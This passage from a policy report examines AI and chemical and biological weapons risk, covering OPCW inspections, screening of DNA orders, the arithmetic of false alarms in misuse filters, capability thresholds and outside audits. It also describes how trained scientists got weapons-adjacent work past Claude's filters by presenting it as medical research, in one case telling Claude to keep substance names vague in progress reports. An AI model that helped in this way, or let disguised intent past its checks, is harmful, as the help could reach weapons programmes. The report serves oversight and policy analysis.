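Chemical scenarios can draw on recent cases. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) lists documented uses in recent years in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and the United Kingdom, and many allegations from the war in Ukraine. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and after inspectors had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile.

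Such cases give planners casualty figures that don't depend on a mathematical model. According to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter carried out an attack on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, which injured 35 people and affected dozens more. They published the finding in January 2026, more than nine years after the attack. A realistic scenario should therefore make ministers choose a response before anyone has established who was responsible.

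However, the record is mostly about states. Planners can learn from it what a government's chemical attack looks like, but it provides little evidence about how often a small group with an AI model would succeed.

Marc-Michael Blum, who wrote the chemical weapons briefing in the set by Reinhold and colleagues, expects future use to be small. He thinks chemical warfare on the scale armies planned for in the cold war, with hundreds or thousands of tonnes of agent, will probably not return unless the norm against these weapons collapses completely. His main reason is that small-scale use is easier to conceal. A state can hide the production of the few grams or kilograms it needs for an assassination or sabotage, but for a war it also needs special munitions, storage sites and trained troops, which are much harder to hide. A small attack is also easier to deny. On the battlefield, Blum expects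 states to prefer less lethal chemicals, such as irritants, because these are less likely to provoke the other members of the treaty into enforcing it.

This seems a sound basis for choosing scenarios, with two reservations. "Small" here refers to the quantity of the chemical, so it includes Aum Shinrikyo's nerve-agent attacks, which made thousands ill. The forecast also depends on governments continuing to enforce the ban, and there are signs that the ban is under strain. OPCW laboratories have confirmed a riot control agent in samples from the front line in Ukraine on three occasions, although the treaty forbids using such agents as a method of warfare. The samples came from Ukrainian investigators and the laboratories only identified the chemical, so the results don't establish who used it.

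### What inspectors can and cannot see

In chemical scenarios, a mismatch between what a government has declared and what inspectors find can serve as a warning sign, which biological scenarios lack. In Syria, for example, the OPCW had resolved only 7 of the 26 problems it had found in the country's declarations by March 2026. More than 100 places may have had some part in the old weapons programme, and OPCW staff had visited 20 locations in the previous year.

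One of those visits would make a good exercise. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons. When they arrived, Syrian officials told them the cylinders were gone. The next day the officials said the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The new Syrian government, which had been cooperating, opened an investigation. Players would have to decide whether this was concealment or carelessness, and how hard to press a government whose help they still needed.

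The treaty also gives governments decisions to make during a response, because the OPCW often has to wait for a request. In March 2026, its Director-General told member states that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative on the alleged use of chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war, and that they had received no sufficiently substantiated request. A scenario should therefore specify which government would ask for help and what evidence it would need.

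The inspectorate may also lack some of the money and staff it needs. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supports "restoring 241 industry inspections", which implies that the number had fallen. Koblentz reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

Blum's point about concealment matters for AI because inspectors are most likely to notice a large programme, while the actors who most need a model's help are probably small groups and individuals. If AI does make chemical attacks easier, much of the added risk may come from the actors that the treaty's inspections are least likely to detect.

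### What AI might add

In 2022, as Reinhold and colleagues recount, a drug company working with a Swiss government laboratory and King's College London showed that an AI model for drug discovery could propose 40,000 molecules, some predicted to be more toxic than a known nerve agent. The researchers produced none of them, and the study did not show that any would be as toxic as predicted or that anyone could make one into a weapon.

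People still cite the result in debates about AI and chemical weapons, but Blum doubts that it describes what most attackers would do. A group with little money has no good reason to develop and test a new chemical when known ones are toxic enough. He also points out that states produced and stockpiled fewer than ten agents in significant quantities during the cold war, which suggests that designing an effective chemical weapon may be as hard as designing an effective drug.

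For groups and individuals, Blum worries more about a model that acts as a "guiding hand". He cites a German case from 2018, in which a supporter of Islamic State with no scientific background produced a small amount of a toxin by following instructions that contacts in Tunisia sent through a messaging service. Police arrested him before he could attack, and Blum doubts that the planned weapon would have worked. The case is some evidence that a novice can make progress with written instructions. But the man's instructors were people, who may have known more than they wrote down, and he completed only one stage of the work. Islamic State itself had far more resources and also produced a chemical agent, but never used it with much success.

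States might use AI differently. Blum suggests that a government could develop new incapacitating chemicals and present this as medical research or riot-control work. It could also buy a struggling start-up that designs drugs with AI, then exploit its technology, perhaps without the staff knowing. In that case, the first warning sign might be a change of ownership, and an official who reviews foreign investments might be best placed to notice it.

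### The lone virus terrorist

Despite this record, most public work on AI and weapons concerns viruses. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) argues that this has left a dangerous gap. In its view, AI companies and their advisers concentrate too much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and so neglect states and organised groups. It also argues that a test about pandemic viruses is a poor proxy for other weapons, because making and using a chemical weapon involves different technical steps. A model might therefore appear safe on the virus test and still give dangerous help with chemistry.

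The complaint about lone attackers applies more to the companies' tests than to the exercises, because NTI's scenario involved a trained group and RAND's involved rival states. The complaint about viruses applies to both exercises and to Active Site's laboratory trial, whose tasks were proxies for a virologist's skills.

Hersman and Nelson say that some companies, which they don't name, publish their tests for pandemic risks but no details of any chemical tests. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI's published safety assessment of its o1 model evaluated biological risks but not chemical ones. Blum disputed OpenAI's reasons for leaving out chemical risks, and in January 2025 he knew of no public study designed to assess what AI adds to chemical weapons risks.

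Developers have since published some chemical work, including Amazon's trial of attack plans and Scale AI's DualChem benchmark. The Amazon result gives Hersman and Nelson some support, because parts of the chemical plans came close to the threshold for material uplift, and a company that had tested only biology would have missed that. Virus tests still have some value as a proxy, because a model that has become better at explaining procedures and finding mistakes in one science has probably improved in others too.

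The obvious reply to Hersman and Nelson is that specialists are scarce and should work on whatever could do the most harm. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports António Guterres's warning of "a catastrophe from which the world might never recover", a description that would be hard to apply to a chemical attack. Even if a chemical attack killing 100 people were a hundred times as likely as an engineered pandemic killing 10 million, the pandemic's expected death toll would be a thousand times as large.

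That is a strong reason to give pandemics most of the effort, but a weaker reason to give them all of it. First, the factor of a thousand, like the ranking of events A and B, depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Second, much of the effort can't move from one problem to the other, because a chemist who could write a good chemical test may have little to offer a team of virologists. Third, the value of the next hour of work depends on how much risk it removes, and a company that has tested its model many times for virus risks but never for chemical risks may learn more from a first chemical test than from another virus test.

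Hersman and Nelson also offer an argument to people who care only about pandemics. They write that someone who explores AI for a chemical attack today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow". They give no example, and Aum Shinrikyo moved in the opposite direction, from failed biological attacks to chemical ones. But if a company notices a user planning one kind of attack, that evidence of intent is relevant to every other kind.

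It seems reasonable for developers to test every leading model separately for chemical risks and publish at least the outcome, while still spending more on pandemics. Hersman and Nelson want a "fundamental rebalancing" of the whole field. They may be right, but they don't provide the figures their case needs on how much effort each threat receives now.

### The chemical weapons inspectorate studies AI

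The OPCW has the specialists to help with such tests but no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. In January 2025, a temporary working group of 15 experts from 14 countries began a year-long study for the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. The group's report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that tools which speed up ordinary chemistry could also reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify a toxic chemical. The group based this judgement on published research and expert presentations, and did not measure how much a model helped anyone.

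Its most useful finding for scenario writers concerns "cloud laboratories", where customers send instructions over the internet and machines at the provider's site do the physical work. The experts cite a RAND study that identified 15 organisations offering such services. A language model can't supply a facility, but an attacker who could rent one would not need their own equipment or much practical skill. The provider could check who the customer was and refuse the work, which adds another party to the scenario that could intervene. The group thinks this combination of automation and remote access could change the traditional signs of a weapons programme, because officials who watch purchases of chemicals and equipment might see only part of what was happening.

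Half of the group's 16 recommendations are about how the OPCW itself could use AI. They include using software to help staff process governments' declarations, training inspectors with simulations, and hiring data scientists. The experts also want the organisation to use AI to map unlisted chemicals that resemble known agents, to prepare inspectors better for new threats. That would be valuable, but the results would be as sensitive as the 2022 list of molecules, which its creators did not publish.

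In March 2026 the Director-General told member states that the board still had to formally adopt the report and that he would then have to endorse it. Governments have meanwhile shown interest in AI's benefits. People's Daily's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026) reports that Xie Yuansheng, a Chinese vice minister, offered to help develop shared AI tools for the prohibition of chemical weapons when he opened a four-day workshop on AI and chemical safety in Hangzhou in September.

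The working group also wants the OPCW to list signs of AI misuse so that national authorities can recognise them. Some of those signs would appear in the records of software companies, which chemical weapons inspectors have no routine reason to visit.

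## Monitoring: what can be watched, and by whom

Monitoring means collecting information repeatedly so that someone notices a warning sign in time to act. AI companies can see signs of a weapons project that treaty inspectors never will, but they are only one of four groups that monitor.

| What they watch | Who watches | What it can reveal | How early | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | Developers | What someone is trying to learn or plan | Often before any laboratory work | The developer, then police or intelligence services |
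| Orders for synthetic DNA | Suppliers | Who wants which genetic material, and whether they have a good reason | Before the customer receives it | The supplier, then police |
| Disease in the population | Health agencies | That people are falling ill in an unusual pattern | Only after a release | Hospitals and health ministers |
| Intentions and programmes of hostile actors | Intelligence services | Who wants a weapon, and why | Perhaps years ahead, perhaps never | Ministers, police and diplomats |

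The earlier a sign appears, the more innocent explanations it usually has. A question to a chatbot about a virus nearly always comes from a student, a patient or a scientist. Six hospital wards full of people with the same rare disease are much harder to explain innocently, but by then any attack has already happened.

### Five cases at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published what it believes is the first account by a private company of how people may have misused its platform for biological weapons work. Its report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes five cases, all involving working scientists. The company withheld their names, institutions and countries.

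The first case began in May, when an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project was gain-of-function research on a virus, which means altering it to give it new or stronger properties. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a service that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. It told government authorities and the other affected AI companies, banned the accounts, and worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, but the operator was back within days.

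In another case, a researcher spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters had confined this work to its weakest models, and the company estimates that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

The other three users got further. One had a much stronger model draft an entire grant application on how certain viruses escape the immune system, which took about an hour. The other two, researchers with state support, used Claude to design molecules based on venoms or toxins, mostly for what they said were medical purposes. One of them told Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports. The filters let most of this work through because Anthropic had built them mainly to keep novices away from known weapons. The company says filters can't reliably detect a specialist's intent.

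Intent is hard to judge because the same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and a specialist who meant harm would describe the project as medicine. Scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic cites the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Reading every message they wrote would not have revealed what their managers wanted.

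Anthropic does not claim that any of the five meant harm, so Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, went beyond the evidence. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, who says that nobody can tell from these cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. The diseases involved are current public health threats, and armies study such diseases to protect their troops. Koblentz accepts that hiding one's identity can be a sign of a secret programme, but it can also mean that a scientist wanted the best tools for an ordinary career.

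Anthropic banned the two venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer the service, so it didn't have to determine what they intended. This makes enforcement easier, but it means the bans are not evidence of weapons work. They also don't show what the company would do about an identical project in a country where Claude is available.

Anthropic chose the five cases as notable examples, so they can't show how common such projects are. Better evidence comes from a separate check of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, which found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

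The cases also provide little evidence about novices, because Anthropic's five users had training and institutional backing. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw the chief threat as AI lowering the barrier for less skilled actors and states.

### A hundred people among a billion

Dangerous users are so rare that even an excellent filter will flag mostly harmless people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI model has 1 billion users and 100 of them are malicious. The company's filter catches 95% of the malicious users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. A second review then keeps 99% of the correct flags and 0.1% of the false ones.

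| Stage | Malicious users | Harmless users | Chance that a given person is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 999,999,900 | 1 in 10 million |
| After the filter | 95 | about 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,500 |
| After the second review | 94 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |

The calculation is easiest in odds:

odds after a check = odds before it × (share of malicious users flagged ÷ share of harmless users flagged)

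The filter multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.001, or 950. That is a very good filter, but the odds start at 1 to 10 million, so a flagged person is still almost certainly harmless. The second review multiplies the odds by another 990.

The second review looks nearly as good as the filter only because the example assumes that the two make unrelated mistakes. In practice, a false alarm may look dangerous to any reviewer, for instance when a virologist is describing their own work. If the reviewer kept 5% of the false alarms instead of 0.1%, 50,000 harmless people would remain on the list.

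The number of people wrongly flagged also depends on whether the error rate is per person or per message. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and each user sends 100 of them, it will flag about 9.5% of harmless users at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, if the errors are independent). Among a billion harmless users, that is 95 million people, compared with 1 million if the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of users.

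Staff time is also a limit. Spending five minutes on each of the million false alarms would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 50 people. A company would probably automate much of the second review too, and keep its specialists for the thousand or so remaining cases.

### What the false alarms cost

To find 94 malicious users, the company in the example has to look closely at the conversations of a million harmless ones. Some of these harmless users will have asked about an illness, a legal dispute or an unpublished discovery. If the company then sent every remaining name to the police, more than nine in ten of the people it reported would be innocent.

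Monitoring also requires records. Anthropic argues that developers need to retain some data to spot misuse, and to use information about accounts and institutions to check that users are legitimate. An investigator can't reconstruct a months-long project if the messages have been deleted. But these records would also be valuable to a thief or an overreaching government, and nearly all of them concern people who have done nothing wrong.

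False alarms are also unevenly distributed. Suppose that 10 million of the billion users study or work in biology or medicine, and that they account for nine-tenths of the false alarms. The filter then wrongly flags 9% of them, but only 0.01% of everyone else. It therefore does the most harm to people who might use the model to develop a treatment.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. When the filter blocks a question, a less capable model answers instead. In August Anthropic narrowed the filter, which reduced switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. People could then ask about laboratory results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions, but the filter still diverted questions on virology, toxicology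 and molecular design. Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic says the narrower filter still "generally" triggers on harmful requests. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't give the miss rate, which anyone judging the trade-off would want along with the false-positive rate.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens to the person flagged. A broad filter may be reasonable if that person only gets a slightly worse answer, but a police visit is much more serious and should require much stronger evidence. Anthropic also offers a version with looser safeguards to life scientists who pass a check. This should prevent many false alarms, because the strict filter no longer covers those scientists. But it protects less well against trained scientists, as did managed access in NTI's exercise.

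### Orders for synthetic DNA

Monitoring is easier for suppliers of synthetic DNA than for AI companies. The suppliers have far fewer customers, and each customer wants a physical product and usually has an institution that the supplier can contact. In synthesis screening, the supplier compares the order with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins and checks the customer. A supplier that finds a problem can ask questions, refuse the order or report it. This screening does not help against chemical weapons.

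RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three ways for a government to expand screening: voluntary guidance, conditions on public money, and a legal requirement. The United Kingdom currently uses the first and the United States the second, while the European Union has proposed the third but not yet adopted it.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new national screening policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), everyone who receives federal funding for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers that check both customers and sequences. These rules apply to suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily to the developers of AI tools. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),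 a federal agency, will write the standards and tests. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organisations, adds that the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers.

The new U.S. DNA screening policy, which covers federal grantees, comes fully into force in October 2027 (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years, and flagged orders will go to federal authorities such as the FBI. An organisation that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

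This is executive policy rather than a statute, so a later president can change it, as has happened before. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, tied screening to federal funding under a 2023 order, and then reversed course in mid-2025. The United States still has no single biosecurity law with enforceable penalties, beyond a programme that covers certain listed agents and toxins. Both houses of Congress have bills on screening, and NTI wants legislators to merge them into one law for the whole market. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), whose signatories include life scientists and former White House officials, also called in June for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

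The European Union may go further with the European Biotech Act, a regulation proposed on 16 December 2025 that the European Parliament and the Council of member governments must both approve (European Parliament, 2025). The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, says the proposal lists synthetic sequences that would be subject to controls and tracing. It recommends licensing the people who may receive products of concern, much as governments control the chemicals used to make illegal drugs (EESC, 2026). The act was still a proposal on 1 June 2026, the date on a cover note to the Commission's text (European Commission, 2026). Until it passes, suppliers follow national rules, which vary.

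Britain relies on the government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which addresses every user and supplier operating in the country. The guidance builds on existing legislation but does not itself create a legal duty to screen. Ministers were considering such a duty in August, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). One option was to amend existing laws to require laboratories to establish that their customers were legitimate.

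The American rules may affect screening abroad before other governments act. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that conditions on access to the US market could spread screening worldwide without a treaty, since foreign suppliers that want American customers have a commercial reason to comply.

*Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent on screening. That figure depends on an assumed likelihood of attack. If the benefit is proportional to that likelihood, screening breaks even when the true likelihood is about 29% of the assumed one (1 ÷ 3.5). Estimates of the likelihood of rare attacks can easily be wrong by more than a factor of 3.5. The argument for screening rests at least as much on its low cost, since free screening software already exists.

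Public reporting on screening could help attackers find weak suppliers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this area. It calls for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, while genetic material stays cheap and easy for legitimate users to buy. It also calls for policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that an attacker can't work out where an order might succeed. Keeping that uncertainty seems right, but it limits what voters and researchers can check. A regulator can reconcile secrecy with public oversight by testing suppliers in private and publishing only overall results.

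### Intentions, and who shares what

No one can tell from a chatbot's logs or an order form what a research programme is for. Koblentz told Gounder that he would look at a scientist's publications, institution and its links, funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Some of this is public, but finding evidence of a weapons programme is work for intelligence services, which can recruit informants and intercept messages. According to Anthropic, US intelligence agencies judged in their 2026 threat assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

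Intelligence can give the longest warning of any form of monitoring, because a state programme may take years. But it may give no warning of a small group that talks to nobody, since such a group leaves little to intercept.

AI companies now hold some of the missing evidence. Anthropic argues that developers will see things governments can't, because researchers reveal unpublished plans when they ask a model for help. That is plausible, but a company sees only the part of a project that someone types into its model, and it doesn't know who ordered the work. An intelligence analyst may know which institution is involved but not what experiment it is running.

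Combining the two can be very valuable. Suppose the company in the invented example compares its final list, of 94 malicious and 1,000 harmless users, with a list from DNA suppliers, who have flagged half of the malicious users and 0.5% of the harmless ones. Both lists would then include 47 malicious people and 5 harmless ones, so about nine in ten of the shared names are real threats, up from one in twelve on the company's list alone.

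But that result again holds only if the errors are independent. If the harmless people on the company's list are mostly virologists, a fifth of them might have placed a flagged order as part of their normal work. The combined list would then hold 47 malicious people and 200 harmless ones, so fewer than one in five of the people on it would be a real threat. Matching the lists would also give suppliers or the state the names of about 1,000 people who had done nothing wrong. A narrower arrangement would let investigators with a court order ask a company only about a named person they already suspect. This would protect privacy better, but it would miss anyone not yet suspected.

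Much of this monitoring is currently voluntary. Gounder points out that no US law required Anthropic to build its filters or publish its report. Certified DNA suppliers, by contrast, will have to report flagged orders, and NTI says that NIST will standardise the timing and procedure. A developer that decides to report a user needs a recipient who can judge the science, and MI5's new AI Threat Assessment Centre might become one in Britain. In the United States, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (Nextgov, 2026) describes an interagency group that will follow advances where AI and biology meet. The group's stated subject is the technology, and assessing reports about individual users is a different job.

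### Disease in the population

Biosurveillance draws on data such as hospital visits, laboratory results and sewage samples. The players in RAND's exercises put it first among their needs, which makes sense because the virus in their scenario escaped by accident, so there was no attacker whose intentions an intelligence service could have discovered before the release. Biosurveillance works the same way whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and it doesn't depend on an AI company's filter having worked.

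Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, an outbreak found 12 days sooner will have 125 cases instead of 1,000. Doctors can then trace contacts and isolate patients while there are still few enough to manage. Early detection helps less with a disease that doesn't spread between people, but it is still useful because some treatments work only if patients receive them early.

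Biosurveillance detects an attack only once people have been infected, so even a perfect system could not prevent the release of a pathogen. Biosurveillance can limit the size of a disaster and perhaps discourage an attacker who wants a very large one.

Disease surveillance also produces false alarms, because unusual clusters of illness are common and nearly all are natural. If an agency declares an emergency for every bad week of influenza, hospitals will soon ignore its warnings.

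The Belfer Center treats Covid-19 as a stress test of existing monitoring systems and examines how they failed. In the weekend-laboratory example, a small failure would be enough to delay confirmation. Software that pooled records from all six hospitals might detect the pattern on the fourth day, but if that day is a Saturday, nobody will test the samples until Monday.

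## Standard procedures: thresholds, playbooks and layered safeguards

A standard procedure is a rule, set in advance, for who will do what if an event happens. In the weekend-laboratory example, it would specify whom the duty doctor should ring on Friday evening and how many similar cases justify the call.

*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes such a rule in use. In 2023 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. Panjabi's team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the trigger. Officials compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years and found no unexpected rise, so Panjabi advised waiting. Without an agreed trigger, officials under pressure to be cautious might have committed billions of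 dollars to vaccines and treatments because of two cases.

Procedures for AI and weapons take three forms. AI companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Governments write playbooks that assign decisions and tasks in a crisis. Layered plans spread independent safeguards across companies, suppliers, police and health agencies, so an attacker who gets past one still faces the others.

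### From a test result to a safeguard

To apply a capability threshold, a company tests its model, for example with benchmarks or uplift trials. Its staff then judge from the results whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company must put stronger safeguards in place, usually before release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the upper one if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with consequences comparable to those of Covid-19 or worse. At the lower threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain its filters,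 its exemptions for trusted users and its protections against theft of the model. At the upper one, it plans to extend these safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats early.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels, High and Critical, and treats biological and chemical abilities as one category. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI must put safeguards in place before deploying a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework "critical capability levels". It also sets earlier alert levels, which give the company time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches a threshold.

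These thresholds are defined by uplift, so they need a baseline. OpenAI's High level uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's upper threshold uses a world with only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline stops small increases from adding up unnoticed. Suppose each of five successive models increases the number of people capable of some harm by 30%. No single release doubles the number, but together they multiply it by 1.3⁵, or about 3.7. A company that compared each model only with the previous one would never find that a model had crossed a threshold set at double. Reflection's trial has this weakness because it compared Beam with a model already in circulation.

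The wording also leaves much to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, objects that the High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million novices tried, that could mean 100 successes or a million. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

Biological design tools have less coverage. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND report (Lee et al., 2026), finds no existing mechanism that ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools. It proposes "if-then" rules, under which a defined hazardous ability would set off a defined policy response. Experts at a 2025 workshop in Paris also favoured such rules, according to *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney et al., 2025).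 One attraction is that officials can act on something measurable when they can't quantify the overall risk.

The response also has to be ready in time. One of Panjabi's proposed triggers is firm evidence that AI lets people do dangerous biological work after much less laboratory practice than before. The response he pairs with it is wider screening at DNA suppliers and automated laboratories. But if screening takes two years to expand, a government that waits for that evidence will be unprotected for two years. Slow measures therefore need early triggers, or should begin without waiting for one.

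### Acting without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but said it could no longer rule this out. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed ordinary safeguards only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. If the company couldn't tell, it had to apply the stronger ones.

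It seems right to apply safeguards before a model is proven dangerous. Laboratory trials are slow and Active Site's was inconclusive, so a company that waited for proof might wait through several generations of models. If missing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as applying the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent all of that harm, they would be worth applying whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. OpenAI used similar reasoning about computer attacks in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

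The drawback is that almost every new model may eventually fail such a test, and the threshold will then no longer distinguish between models. Anthropic (2026) has already had this problem with its threshold for automated AI research. In February it reported that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

A company can also vary the safeguards by user. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of the same underlying model, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on biology. Organisations in biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Under this arrangement, called tiered access, the company has to judge applicants as well as conversations. Applicants are easier to check, but, as with Anthropic's five cases, confirming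 that someone works in a laboratory doesn't establish what they intend.

### Who checks the companies

One objection is that the same company writes the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and profits from the release, and it can also change the threshold. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, one of which revised the upper weapons threshold. The company said the new wording better tracked the threat that concerned it. That may be true, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a change improves the threshold or merely suits the company.

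Competition also makes it harder for companies to commit to safeguards. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI (2025)* reports that OpenAI reserved the right to change its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar protections. This is reasonable in one respect, because one company's filter prevents little harm if the same help is available elsewhere. But if every company can use its rivals' behavior to justify weaker safeguards, protections could weaken across the industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about these limits is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other firms may use Anthropic's change as an excuse.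 It also notes that Anthropic's new risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

Self-reporting can be candid, as when Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. But a less forthcoming company could have made the same mistake without disclosing it.

Outside audits are the main reply to this objection. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements a voluntary accord the companies signed earlier in the autumn. Panjabi points out that the accord largely leaves companies to decide what their safeguards should look like and when a risk is serious enough to act on. An auditor could therefore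 confirm that a company had followed its own rule but might have no agreed standard for judging whether the rule was too weak. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

The companies also choose the auditors, who may not want to lose a client. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, partly addresses this problem because it can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. No such arrangement covers developers outside the agreement. In July, OpenAI said its tests indicated that leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, lacked the same kinds of protection, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*.

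### RAND's nine measures

A threshold at one company does nothing to stop an attacker who uses another company's model, or no model. In August 2026 RAND published a plan with nine overlapping measures against AI-assisted biological attack. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that the plan concentrates on preventing a release and covers only events about ten times the scale of Covid-19 or worse. Covid-19 has about 7 million officially recorded deaths, so by that measure the plan would cover only events with about 70 million deaths or more, which excludes even the 60 million deaths in NTI's exercise. Planners who expect smaller attacks would need to check separately which of the measures help.

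Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* lists four aims for the measures: managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting misuse and deterring attack. RAND's researchers also sorted attackers into six profiles, from a person or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and life sciences nearly match America's. Attackers at opposite ends of that range call for different measures.

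| Aim | Example | Against a lone actor | Against a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage information | Limits on who can use sensitive data and AI tools | Strong, since the person relies on what others provide | Weak, since a state can train its own models and staff |
| Disrupt materials | Checks by suppliers | Strong | Weak, since a state may have its own laboratories |
| Detect misuse | Pooled warnings from AI companies, suppliers and agencies | Useful if the person leaves traces with more than one of them | Depends mostly on intelligence services |
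| Deter attack | Tracing an outbreak to its source and containing it quickly | Uncertain, especially if the person doesn't fear punishment | The main hope, since a state has much to lose |

The hardest case lies between the two ends. RAND's researchers found that ideologically driven groups are hard to deter but fairly easy to disrupt. But money and training make disruption harder, and the fictional group in NTI's exercise had both. Defenders have to rely mostly on detection against such a group.

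*Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) describes two ways to deter an attack. Attackers may hold back because they fear that investigators will trace the release, or because they expect a fast medical response to limit the harm so much that an attack isn't worth the effort. Guerra, the RAND report's lead author, argues that the second works only if governments publicly demonstrate their abilities by responding quickly to natural outbreaks anywhere in the world. The prospect of a fast response could influence a group that wants mass casualties even if it doesn't mind getting caught. Neither kind of deterrence prevents an accident like the one in RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, but a fast response would still limit the damage.

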